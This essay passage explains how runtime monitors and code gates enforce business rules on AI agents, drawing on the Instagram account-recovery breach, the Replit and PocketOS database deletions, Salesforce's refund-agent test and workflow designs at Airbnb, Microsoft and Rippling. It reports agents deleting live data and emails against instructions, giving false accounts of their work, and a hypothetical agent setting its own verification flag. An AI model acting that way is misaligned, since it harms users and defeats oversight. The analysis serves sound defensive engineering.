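Edit automata have another weakness in enforcing R5, because they respond only to actions the program attempts. If an agent closes a case and then does nothing, they have no further action to respond to.

*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents an enforcer that can also act on its own before each tick of the clock. The paper sorts actions into those the enforcer can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe. One of its rules comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and has the same form as R5: when a user asks a company to delete data, the company must do so within 30 days. The enforcer records the request and orders the deletion if it hasn't happened by the deadline. For R5, it would record when the case closed and send the notice itself if the agent had not.

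*In the Nick of Time* (2016) introduced the idea of waiting until just before the deadline. This serves transparency, because the enforcer does not intervene when an agent meets the deadline unaided. For the system to be quick enough, Hublet and colleagues require the time between ticks to exceed δ_S + 2δ_SE + δ_E. Here δ_S is the longest the system needs to report events and carry out orders, δ_SE is the longest a message takes in one direction, and δ_E is the longest the enforcer needs to decide. If these are two seconds, one second and one second, ticks have to be more than five seconds apart, which is easily met with a 24-hour deadline.

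A mail server outage is a bigger worry, because the enforcer's guarantee assumes that it can send the notice. Sending at the last minute leaves no time to try again, so the retailer would do better to send the notice after 20 hours, even though a few notices will then go out earlier than necessary. Even then, the retailer can guarantee only that the message leaves its own system, because it doesn't control the customer's spam filter.

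### What the check has to remember

A gate that checks only the current call can enforce little beyond the $500 threshold in R3, because the other conditions depend on earlier events.

| Rule | Can blocking enforce it? | What the check has to remember | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, identity before refund | Yes | Whether the customer passed the check | A result recorded by the verification service |
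| R2, refunds within amount paid | Yes | Amount paid and refunds so far, across all cases | No gap between checking and recording |
| R3, second approval above $500 | Yes | Requester, approver and what was approved | Separate accounts for the two people |
| R4, no double payment on retry | Yes | Every request identifier already used | The same identifier on every retry |
| R5, notice within 24 hours | No | Closing time and whether a notice went out | A timer that sends the notice |

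Specifying exactly what a check must remember can expose a gap in a rule. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) expresses "no use of data without earlier consent" as a formula in which every use implies that consent was given once before. In the same form, R1 would be "at all times, a refund to a customer implies that the customer once passed an identity check." Read literally, "once" includes a check from three years ago. The retailer has to decide whether the check must belong to the same case, which was implicit in its old diagram.

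Checking R2 requires summing earlier refunds. Databases do this routinely, but it is newer for enforcers that can initiate actions themselves. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) presents the first such tool that can handle sums and similar calculations. A gate, like a gateway, can also wrongly approve two simultaneous cases on one order unless the check and the update form a single database transaction.

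### Trustworthy data and other routes

A monitor can enforce a rule only if a program can decide, for any history, whether the rule still holds. "Stop and call a colleague if the customer seems to be in distress" fails this test because no calculation on the retailer's records can determine whether a customer seems distressed. The retailer could have a second model flag messages that show distress and a gate send every flagged case to a person, but the gate would not send cases where the model missed the distress.

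A gate cannot enforce even a simple condition if the agent supplies the data it checks. Suppose the gate for R1 reads a field called `identity_verified`, and the agent has a tool that sets it. The agent can then pass the gate by setting the field, without changing the gate's code. Schneider rules this out by requiring that the monitored program cannot write to the monitor's state. For the retailer, only the verification service should be able to set the field. R4 has the same weakness if the agent makes up a new request identifier for every retry, so the application should assign the identifier when the request arrives.

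The monitor also has to cover every route to the forbidden result. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages after reading a file has to name every way to send a message, and that a system may offer many, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) proves that a monitor cannot enforce the absence of an action it cannot suppress. At the retailer, money can also leave through a goodwill voucher, a price correction, a file of bank transfers or a general-purpose tool for running database commands. A gate on `issue_refund` covers none of these, so someone has to find them and decide whether a voucher counts as a refund.

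The events reported to the monitor must match what happened. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) makes developers responsible for ensuring that each action reports the right event. After the kind of crash that R4 guards against, the monitor's history lacks the payment, so a retry looks legitimate. The usual remedy is to have the payment provider reject repeated identifiers, because the provider knows which payments it made.

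### A blocked refund is still unfinished

An agent that does nothing satisfies R1 to R4. Schneider shows the same limit with a shop. Once the customer has paid, an automaton can stop the seller from doing anything except serving the customer, but it can't make the seller act.

Suppose the gate rejects a $540 refund because nobody has approved it. A good agent requests approval and tries again later. A worse one apologises and closes the case, or tells the customer the refund has gone through. Neither response breaks R1 to R4, and R5 is satisfied as long as some notice goes out, even if it contains false information.

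An error message that names the missing approval makes the good outcome more likely, but the model still has to act on it. For a firmer guarantee, the retailer can put every rejected refund in a staff queue with a deadline. This creates a new obligation, which needs a timer as R5 does. The timer can pass the case to a manager after two days, but no monitor can make the decision for the manager.

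## Incident reports: actions taken without a required check

For six weeks in the spring of 2026, Instagram sent password reset links to email addresses that were not linked to the accounts. An AI support tool handled the requests, and the system failed to make an identity check similar to R1. Press reports mostly blamed the chatbot and Instagram's owner, Meta, denies that the AI was at fault, but the missing check explains the breach in either case.

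### The Instagram account recovery breach

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that its new support assistant could answer questions and act on requests, including resetting passwords. Help for people locked out of their accounts began with selected cases in the US and Canada.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes how the recovery tool failed. Locked-out users could ask it to email them a reset link. The system should have checked that the address they gave matched the one on the account and rejected the request if it didn't. Instead, it sent the link to whatever address the requester gave. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

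The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31. The true number may be lower, as SecurityWeek explained, because Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication that had a password reset through the tool and that an outsider had probably entered, and some of those resets may have come from the real owners. Internal documents gave a broader count of roughly 34,000 affected accounts, according to *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, a New York Times report by Isaac and Tan (2026). Attackers breached 20,000 of those accounts and changed the user names of more than 3,500. The victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the dormant account of the Obama White House.

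These were silent violations, with no error for the system to report, because a wrongful reset sent a link and changed a password just as a legitimate one did. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Meta discovered the problem on the day that instructions for exploiting it began to spread on the messaging service Telegram. The people who published the method said it failed against every account with two-factor authentication. That check was part of login, separate from account recovery, and it still worked after the recovery check had failed.

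### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check

Most press reports described a chatbot that gave in to attackers. According to a Reuters story that Inside Retail ran as *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*, hackers "persuaded" the chatbot to reset credentials without verifying identity. In the first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the attackers only had to ask for access.

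Meta's lawyers gave a different explanation in the Nebraska letter, writing that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" had left the address unchecked. A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*) that some back-end checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". A week after the Nebraska letter, Meta told affected users about a bug in the account recovery system in its *Notice of security incident* (2026), which did not mention AI.

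Both explanations come from sources with limited information or an interest in the answer. The attackers could see the conversation but not the code behind it. Meta has the code and the logs, but it also sells AI agents, and it introduced one for business customers in the same week as the Nebraska letter. The public evidence fits Meta's technical explanation fairly well, because the published conversations show little sign that the chatbot resisted and had to be persuaded. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, argued that the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, the use of crafted text to override a model's instructions. In his view, Meta had simply given a support bot the power to complete an account recovery on its own.

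In both versions, the lost invariant is that a reset link goes only to an address the account's owner has already registered. Whether Meta relied on the model or on code to enforce this, the enforcement failed, and the function that sent the links accepted a request it should have rejected. Such a function is a *permissive tool*, one that runs any well-formed call, even one that business policy forbids. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

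The word "already" matters in that invariant because, according to several press accounts, the assistant added a new address to the account before the reset. If it could do that, a check against the addresses currently on the account would pass, just as the retailer's gate for R1 would if the agent could set `identity_verified` itself. The check has to use addresses that were on the account before the recovery request began, or require proof of ownership before anyone adds a new one.

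The two explanations suggest different repairs. Someone who blames persuasion might train the model to be more suspicious, which would make wrongful resets rarer without ruling them out. Meta instead promised to fix the check at the start of recovery, so that the system verifies the address before any reset begins. That would make the function a *self-enforcing tool*, one that checks the relevant policy itself and returns an error when a call breaks it. This repair works under either explanation, because the function would reject the request even if an attacker had fooled the model.

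Meta's version of events should also worry companies that already keep their rules in code. Instagram's account recovery did not meet Anderson's condition of complete mediation, because at least one route to a reset had no working check. Meta told Nebraska that it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms, which amounts to a search for other routes without a working check. Meanwhile, it left its other AI products running. Isaac and Tan saw internal documents that recorded a decision to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password.

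Meta has not said in its notices whether the faulty code predates the AI tool. If Instagram's earlier recovery forms compared the addresses and the new route did not, Meta lost the rule when it moved account recovery to an agent. If the fault already existed, the tool gave the public an easy way to reach it.

### Rules that existed only as text: Replit and PocketOS

Two well-known deletions involved coding agents, which write and run software for developers. These were failures of software operations, since neither company was replacing a business workflow. But in both cases, a rule existed only as text, and the agent had a permission that let it break that rule.

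In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune reported that a "code and action freeze" was in force and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent could still delete the data because it had access to the live database while doing development work.

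Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent working in development then could not reach the live data even if it ignored a freeze. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risk to their code.

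Much of the coverage quoted the agent's explanation, in which it "admitted" to panicking. That explanation is weak evidence about the cause because the same model generated it, and it is not a record of what the software did. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later did.

The second deletion, in April 2026, hit PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. Techzine, relying largely on the founder, Jer Crane, reported that an agent was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing) when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it. It used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but carried broad rights on Railway, the cloud platform that hosted the company's data. A single call deleted a storage volume and the backups stored on it. The newest remaining restore point was months old.

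PocketOS kept its safety rules in prompts and configuration files, where nothing enforced them. The token permitted the deletion, and Railway's interface required no confirmation before carrying it out. If the token had covered only its intended function, the call would have failed, whatever the agent had concluded about the credentials. Separate backups would have made the deletion much less damaging, though they would not have prevented it.

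*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for giving agents their own credentials, lists four kinds of failure drawn from incidents. In one, the agent's credentials allow far more than the task needs. In another, a safeguard runs inside the process it is supposed to constrain, so whatever subverts the agent can subvert the safeguard too. A third is the shared-account problem, which would undermine R3 because a service can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for.

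A rule kept as text can also be lost from the model's context before the model can follow it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence group, who had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when it summarised its conversation history, as agents do to save space. An agent could lose R1 in the same way during a long conversation about a refund, whereas a gate outside the model would not depend on the summary.

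*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes a case in which the rules for one folder loaded only when the agent opened files with a particular tool. The agent edited files by typing commands, so it never received the rules, and a corrupted file spread to the backups. Loading the rules does not guarantee that an agent follows them. In another case, the agent twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work on the code) while the software showed fourteen rules as active.

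### Robodebt: an unlawful rule applied consistently

A rule written in code can still be a bad rule. From 2015, the Australian government used software to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. If the recipient did not supply payslips, the software divided the recorded income evenly among the fortnights.

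Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and received benefits for the second half. They earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The software would assume they had earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and calculate a debt from the difference. The same method gave the right answer for someone with a steady wage.

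In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

The averaging software did what its designers had specified, so a monitor that enforced the formula would have found no violations. The scheme broke a rule that nobody had put into the software: a debt must be based on what the person earned in the fortnight concerned. Before the automation, government staff had more often sought evidence from employers, so Robodebt also removed a check when it replaced an older process, although in this case code replaced people.

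The coded formula made the same mistake for every person with irregular work. An agent that estimated each person's income from the file might also have made many mistakes, but probably not the same one for all of them. The formula's fault was as easy to find as the retailer's mistyped threshold, but finding it did not help until someone with the power to stop the scheme accepted that the formula was unlawful. A company that recovers its old rules to enforce them on an agent therefore has to check that the rules should be enforced.

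### What incident reports can establish

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure is possible and how it happens. Engineers at other companies can then check their own systems for the same weakness without knowing how common such failures are. After reading Meta's letter, they can look for any route to a password reset that does not verify the address, and after reading about the PocketOS case, for tokens with more permissions than their purpose requires.

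The evidence for the path varies in quality. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* grades it case by case and classes the folder-rules failure as reproduced. Meta's letter is a formal notice from the company with the most complete records, so it is good evidence that the check failed but weaker evidence of how much blame the AI tool deserves. Investigators could settle more of these questions if logs recorded approvals and actions in a structured form. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that if OpenClaw deleted the emails through a general command line, a log could show an unapproved command but not which emails it removed.

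Incident reports are a poor guide to how often failures occur, because they rarely include the number of cases that went well. Taken at face value, the 20,225 wrongful resets would be about 1% of the total if Meta's tool handled 2 million resets during the breach, but about 0.1% if it handled 20 million. Even the true share would predict little about the next six weeks, since attackers made these requests on purpose and the number of requests depended on how many people knew about the flaw.

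The reported incidents are also not a representative sample. *Agent Authenticator* chose five incidents to illustrate different mechanisms, so they don't show which mechanism is most common. Journalists hear about a defaced White House account sooner than about missing messages, such as the customer surveys that agents failed to send at Vivint, a home security company. Wrongful refusals, such as an overcautious check that locks a customer out of an account, are failures too, but they attract less attention. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* found three episodes in which software blocked an action that the user had clearly authorised, and offered no way forward.

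These reports also do not establish whether the old system did better. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security that account thieves were fooling human support staff long before chatbots. The *Isgur v. Meta complaint* (2024), a class action filed well before the AI tool's launch, alleges that hacking rose sharply after Meta cut its support staff. It cites a letter from state attorneys general about a steep one-year rise in complaints of account takeovers. These are allegations, and a rise in complaints does not show what share of resets went to the wrong person.

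Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30%, in relative terms, in the US and Canada that year. The company credited AI, but it had also improved its recognition of familiar devices and added identity checks by selfie video, so the agent's share of the gain is unclear. The figure also doesn't show how many impostors were let in, and a system that granted every request would let in all of them while still recovering every owner's account. A fair comparison would measure, on similar requests, the share of owners each system turned away and the share of impostors it let in.

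## Company accounts of moving between workflows and agents

No company appears to have published such a comparison between an agent and the system it replaced, but several have described what they changed and why. Salesforce and Microsoft moved decisions out of the model and into code. Airbnb added a model to a platform built on workflows, and Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel software, gave its agent more freedom.

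### A refund agent at Salesforce and the surveys at Vivint

Salesforce sells business software, including Agentforce, a platform that other companies use to build agents. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a test from early 2025 in which an engineer tried to trick an early refund agent by typing "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund.

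The model accepted the sentence as true. Mui, who heads software engineering for Agentforce, stresses that nobody had jailbroken it, meaning that nobody had used special text to override its instructions. A filter that screens messages for attacks might therefore have let the sentence through. No real customer took part and Mui reports no payment, so the test shows that the model treated R1 as satisfied, but not whether the refund function would have rejected the request.

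Vivint, a home security company, used Salesforce's Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers and instructed it to send a satisfaction survey at the end of each conversation. Sometimes the agent didn't send one, for no known reason. According to LongPort, an investor news service, Vivint and Salesforce then set up "deterministic triggers" to send the surveys. A trigger is code that runs whenever a certain event occurs, so the survey now goes out when the conversation ends, whatever the model does. The platform still has to detect that the conversation has ended, which may be hard when a customer just closes the browser.

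A long prompt may have contributed. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Salesforce's technology chief for Agentforce, said that models begin to leave out instructions when they get more than eight. He gave no data, and the number surely varies with the model. The retailer's five rules, plus a few instructions about tone, greetings and when to call a colleague, would quickly exceed eight.

Salesforce's own customer story, *Agentforce helps Vivint deliver seamless customer service day and night*, reports that the agent resolves 20% of cases without staff and that chat is among Vivint's best channels for customer satisfaction. It does not mention the missing surveys, but it describes two early problems. The agent did not reliably pass customers to a person when they asked, and it assumed their feedback instead of requesting it. Engineers dealt with both by adjusting the instructions and watching real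 conversations. That may be good enough for feedback requests, but they still depend on the model following its instructions.

The missing surveys could also have made the average satisfaction score too high, if the agent tended to skip the survey after long, difficult conversations. It isn't publicly known which conversations had no survey, or whether the score dates from before or after the repair.

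### Taking the identity check away from the model

In the earlier version of Agentforce, the model chose every step as it went along. According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, this meant that the platform could not enforce a sequence, kept no record of which mandatory steps a customer had finished, and could take different steps for identical requests. Salesforce had a reason to emphasize these faults because the guide promotes the replacement, but a vendor is unlikely to invent faults in a product its customers already use.

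The replacement has two main parts, Agent Graph and Agent Script. Agent Graph, which Mui presented in *Agentforce's Agent Graph* in October 2025, represents a process as a graph in which each node is a task and each edge is a permitted move to another task. The software stores the customer's position in the graph, so a home builder's agent can answer an unrelated question about the weather in Austin and then return to the inquiry form. Earlier agents tended to lose track of the form. Developers write the process in Agent Script, a language that has been generally available since February 2026. It mixes lines of logic that run as code with lines of prompt that go to the model.

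Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* gives sample code for an identity check. Applied to a refund, it works like this:

1. A customer asks for money back. Before sending anything to the model, the software reads a stored variable called `verified`.
2. The variable is false, so the software moves the conversation to a part of the agent that handles only identity.
3. The model asks for the necessary details in its own words, and a verification function checks them.
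4. If the function returns success, `verified` becomes true and the routing starts again. Only now does the model read the request and choose between orders, general questions and a human colleague.

The engineer's "very verified email" no longer helps, because the variable stays the same however the model reads the email. Every path to a refund goes through verification, as in the retailer's old diagram.

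Developers can also hide a tool from the model until a condition holds. In Salesforce's *AvailableWhenFiltering*, a support-ticket agent has a delete function, but the software removes it from the model's list of tools unless the user is an administrator. Unlike with a gate, the model cannot propose the call.

Hiding the refund function until `verified` is true would enforce R1, but it would not make the agent carry out the check, and the conversation could drift among the remaining tools. Salesforce therefore recommends the forced transition for critical steps. However, the sample code is stricter than R1 because it also makes customers prove their identity before they can ask a general question. They shouldn't have to do that to find out how long the retailer accepts returns. The same page shows how to attach a forced transition to a single part of the agent, which would fit R1 better.

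### Gaps that a script can leave

The guarantee depends on how the developer writes the script. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that controls a tool, as the retailer's model could with the `identity_verified` field. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agent Script* explains that a developer can fix a transition in code or offer it to the model as an optional tool. Two refund agents written in Agent Script could therefore treat R1 quite differently, and a buyer would have to read the scripts to see how each one handles it.

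The verification function also has to prove the customer's identity. One agent in Salesforce's *Agent Script Examples* asks for an email address, sends a code to it and checks the code that the customer types back. A correct code proves only that the customer can read that mailbox. To prove identity, the function also has to compare the address with the one on the account, a check that was missing in Meta's breach. The refund function still has to check that the order belongs to the verified customer, because a true-or-false variable doesn't record which customer the agent verified.

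Salesforce documents that code placed after the model's turn can fail to run. If a developer marks a tool's output as displayable, the platform leaves the loop as soon as the model selects that output to show the customer, and skips any code due to follow, including checks. Salesforce advises moving essential logic to the start of the next part of the agent. That may not help with R5, because a closed case might have no next part.

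The code block before the model's turn runs when the conversation enters that part of the agent, and again after every tool call and every new message, so a payment placed there could go out several times. The model can also repeat a tool call if the condition that makes the tool available stays true afterwards, as `verified` would after a refund. Salesforce suggests a second variable that makes the tool unavailable once it has run. The retailer should also keep the database constraints for R2 and R4, because they would still hold if a developer forgot that variable.

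The architects' guide works through an example of a bank transfer in which code checks the accounts, the amount, a transfer limit and the balance before the transfer function becomes available. The function then takes the accounts and the amount from stored variables, so the model can't alter them. But when an amount exceeds the limit, the options the agent offers the customer include splitting it into several transfers. This is helpful if the limit exists only to cap a single payment, but if it exists to limit what a thief can take, the agent is suggesting the same workaround that the retailer's clerk used to avoid a second signature.

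### Whether Salesforce lost trust in language models

In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* repeats a quotation from Sanjna Parulekar, a marketing executive at the company: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was backing away from the models and said it was using them more deliberately. In an interview for Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, said the aim was greater control. He called language models remarkable but insufficient alone, and said 90% consistency was not acceptable in finance or healthcare.

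The dates support part of the denial, since Mui had presented Agent Graph two months before the report. The models also still conduct the conversations and choose among the permitted paths. In *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, Keenan defends the company on these grounds and argues that software for regulated work always needed such controls. He concedes that customers had reason to complain if vendors had sold them autonomy without such controls. Whatever its executives felt about the models, Salesforce did switch from using the model to using code to enforce the order of steps.

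The percentages cited in this debate have little evidence behind them. Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won't Get You Predictable AI Agents* puts compliance with written instructions at 95% and calls a 5% failure rate on order returns unacceptable for most companies. But the page doesn't specify the model, the task or the number of trials, so the figure is better read as a claim about what customers won't tolerate than as a measurement.

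Salesforce also found a rule that worked badly as a strict ban. *The "Intern" in the Machine*, an essay from Salesforce, recounts that the company's customer service agent had started recommending competitors' software, so the company forbade it to mention any other company's product. The agent then couldn't help customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The company lifted the ban, and the agent was told instead to act in the customer's best interest while remembering that it represents Salesforce. The agent will sometimes misjudge how to apply this instruction, but a list of forbidden names couldn't separate good advice from bad, and an unwise recommendation does less harm than a refund to an impostor.

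### Airbnb kept workflows for claims and payments

Airbnb built its first platform for automated customer conversations around workflows. *Intelligent Automation Platform*, a post by its engineers, explains that staff drew each workflow by dragging steps onto a canvas and setting the conditions for moving between them. Some steps used machine learning, for example to predict what had gone wrong on a trip, but conversations could only follow the paths that staff had drawn.

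Someone had to draw a workflow for every scenario, which limited how much Airbnb could automate. *Evolving a Conversational AI Platform for Production LLM Applications*, ZenML's summary of Airbnb's account, describes the second version of the platform, which runs an agent loop. The model receives the customer's message along with details such as past conversations and the current trip.

The actions and workflows from the first version became tools in the second. This preserves the rules within each workflow, but not rules that span several workflows. If the retailer turned its identity check and its payment process into separate tools, each would run its steps in the right order, but the agent could still call the payment tool before the identity check. To keep R1, the payment workflow would itself have to look up the result of the identity check.

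According to ZenML, Airbnb thought that it was "too early to fully rely on" language models for millions of customers, and that workflows might be better for sensitive operations with strict data checks, such as claim processing. *Skipper*, by Airbnb engineers Gamba and Sergiyenko, describes the company's workflow engine of the same name, which had been in production for more than a year and had over 15 uses, including insurance claims, payments and scheduled financial operations.

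Airbnb built Skipper because engineers had no single place to read what happened to a claim, not in response to agents. Teams had spread the logic of individual processes across message queues, scheduled jobs and repair scripts. Skipper puts the steps into one program and saves the result of each action. After a crash, it reruns the program from the start, using the saved results instead of repeating completed actions.

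This only works if the program makes the same decisions each time, so anything unpredictable has to go into an action. A language model could serve as an action that reads a claimant's letter. Once Skipper had saved the model's reading, a restart would reuse it. Skipper does not remove the crash problem behind R4, so Gamba and Sergiyenko advise developers to write actions that are safe to repeat.

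By November 2026 Airbnb also had a support assistant that could trigger changes to accounts. According to the abstract of a talk at QCon San Francisco (2026), its protections are code that removes disguised text, classifiers that screen the customer's messages and the agent's drafts, and a step that deletes blocked messages from the history so that they can't influence later replies. These protections all work on text. ZenML mentions a feature that is closer to business rules. It stops a tool from running with bad values, such as an invalid setting for a listing. Neither source reports how often any of these measures worked.

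### Microsoft turned repeated agent runs into fixed workflows

Microsoft's cloud networking group started with agents and moved towards workflows. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. When a new kind of incident arrives, an agent investigates it. The agent can read data freely, but a person has to approve any change. If the agent solves the problem, software turns the record of the run into a template. The template lists the tool calls in order, the conditions the agent acted on, and the points that need approval, with variables in place of details such as device names.

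Repeated success then moves the template through two further stages. In the hybrid stage the steps are fixed and the model only interprets, classifies or summarises information. In the deterministic stage there is no model at all. The default conditions are:

| Change | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Agent to hybrid | At least 10 successful runs; no safety violations; the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs; all generated tests pass; no recent override by a person |
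| Hybrid to deterministic | At least 50 successful runs; the model's classifications at least 99% consistent; a rule that covers every variation in the inputs so far; all tests pass without the model; a person reviews the logic |
| Back towards the agent | A run fails, a safety violation occurs or a test that used to pass now fails |

Ten runs are weak evidence of safety, because an agent that breaks a rule in 26% of runs has a 5% chance of completing ten without a violation, by the earlier calculation for clean tests. Human approval of changes reduces the risk at this stage. After the last stage, assurance comes mainly from the code, which an engineer can read and test before it runs.

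But the code contains only what appeared in the runs. Suppose the retailer used this method and its first 60 refunds were all below $500. The resulting workflow would have no approval step, yet it would pass the tests generated from those refunds. Malik acknowledges that a pattern with too few observations can advance too early and relies on the human reviewer to catch such cases, but the reviewer would have to know R3 already to notice that it is missing.

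Over eight months, the deterministic share of runs rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% were hybrid, and agents directed the remaining 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. The drop in cost per incident is consistent with the new mix of runs. If a hybrid run uses a tenth of the tokens of an agent run, as Malik's ranges suggest, the new mix needs 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.28 of the original tokens per incident, a fall of 72%. This assumes that all incidents would have used about the same number of tokens if agents had handled them.

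There is less evidence on safety. Malik argues that each stage is at least as safe as the one before, because fixed logic is easier to reproduce and check, but does not report violations by stage. The whole system applied unnecessary fixes in under 5% of cases, with no effect that customers could see. That rate may be acceptable for routine network repairs, but wrong refunds at a rate of 5% would seriously harm the retailer.

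One deterministic workflow broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and the code could no longer read it. The system moved the workflow back to the hybrid stage, where the model could interpret the new format, and made it deterministic again after a series of clean runs. An old-style engine would have stopped until an engineer fixed the code. The system could recover because the failure was obvious. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have used the wrong ones, and the system would not have moved the workflow back unless a test covered that case.

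In Malik's approach at Microsoft, an agent's reliable record is the reason to replace it with code. Salesforce's essay compares today's agents to interns and predicts the opposite, that companies will loosen their scripts as the agents prove reliable. Microsoft's approach makes more sense for a step like the identity check, because an agent that performs the same check every time adds cost and a small risk of error without adding any useful judgement. Salesforce's prediction is more plausible for conversation, where a fixed script would often be unsuitable.

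### Rippling's case for fewer fixed paths

Rippling moved the other way, from a workflow toward an agent. In *Stop building AI for perfect conditions*, its head of AI, Ankur Bhatt, describes an early design in which a simple router sent each question to one of several separate agents for areas such as payroll and IT. It broke immediately. Asking how many people the company "onboarded" last week could produce a different result from asking how many it "hired". Bhatt concluded that nobody can list in advance all the ways people will use an agent. Instead of mapping more branches, as many teams do, he gave the model more context, more tools and the freedom to choose among them.

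ZenML's *AI-Powered Employee Management Assistant with SQL-Based Data Retrieval* (2026) adds detail from a later talk by Rippling's engineers. Some questions crossed the boundaries between the specialised agents. For example, to explain why an employer had not withheld an employee's benefit deductions, an agent needs personnel, benefits and payroll records together. Rippling replaced the hierarchy with a single agent and swapped many narrow tools for a few general ones. For data questions, the model writes an SQL query and the database calculates the answer, so the model doesn't have to add up salaries.

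These are good reasons to let a model decide how to look something up. People mainly use the assistant to answer questions, although it can also run payroll and hire employees. A mistake in a lookup usually gives a poor answer that somebody can correct. It doesn't send money to a stranger, so Rippling's experience is weak evidence against a fixed identity check. Bhatt himself keeps workflows as tools the agent can call for transactions that have to happen predictably. As with Airbnb's reused workflows, the rules in these workflows apply only once the agent has called the right workflow.

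General tools also affect where a company can put its checks. If one tool reads salaries and another reads device records, a check can block the salary tool for most staff. With a single tool for all data, the check has to inspect the requested data type or the query, or the database has to enforce each user's access rights. ZenML notes that Rippling's engineers did not explain how often the assistant fails or how they guard against harmful queries.

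Rippling relies heavily on repeated tests. It runs a few on every code change and a larger set twice a day before release. Its engineers use Wilson's confidence interval to avoid reading too much into a clean result. After three passes out of three, for example, the lower 95% limit on the true pass rate is only 44%. Such tests are a reasonable way to look for a drop in answer quality, but they can't guarantee R1, just as the retailer's 3,000 clean tests couldn't.

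### Banks and public bodies

No bank, insurer or public body seems to have published a list of the rules its software enforced before it adopted an agent, showing where each rule went afterwards. The closest candidate is Ryt Bank in Malaysia. *Banking Done Right (2025)* describes how the bank replaced a series of screens with a conversation in which customers can make payments. Four agents run the conversation, with deterministic guardrails and human confirmation. The bank's regulator approved the system.

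Confirmation can catch an error such as misreading $45 as $450, if the customer checks the amount, but it doesn't enforce a rule that the customer would be happy to break. As with the retailer's refund form, the old screens may have enforced limits that nobody wrote down, so an outsider would need a list of those limits to judge which ones the new system kept.

Lloyds Banking Group in Britain has tested a financial guidance chatbot with its employees, who do their real banking in a trial version of its app. ZenML's *Building an Agentic Financial Guidance Chatbot from Deterministic Foundations* reports that the bank expected to launch the chatbot to customers later in 2026. Such a trial can reveal faults before the launch, but bank staff are likely to know the products and have little reason to attack the system.

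### Reading accounts that companies write about themselves

Every company here chose what to publish, and the two accounts of Vivint's experience show how much a company can leave out. Salesforce sells the remedy for the failures it describes. Rippling sells its assistant, and Bhatt made his case in a conversation with the head of LangChain, whose tools Rippling uses to build and trace its agents. Malik has no product to promote in the paper, but he is evaluating his own group's system. Airbnb's engineers, who had less to sell, published the least about results.

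The accounts are most useful for showing how a design works and how it can fail. Salesforce's warning about skipped code is unflattering to the company and specific enough for a developer to test quickly. Claims of improvement need more support, because models, prompts and customers all changed over the same months. Malik acknowledges that the cost figures do not come from a controlled comparison. A newer model might also reject the "very verified email", which would improve the old refund agent's results without guaranteeing R1.

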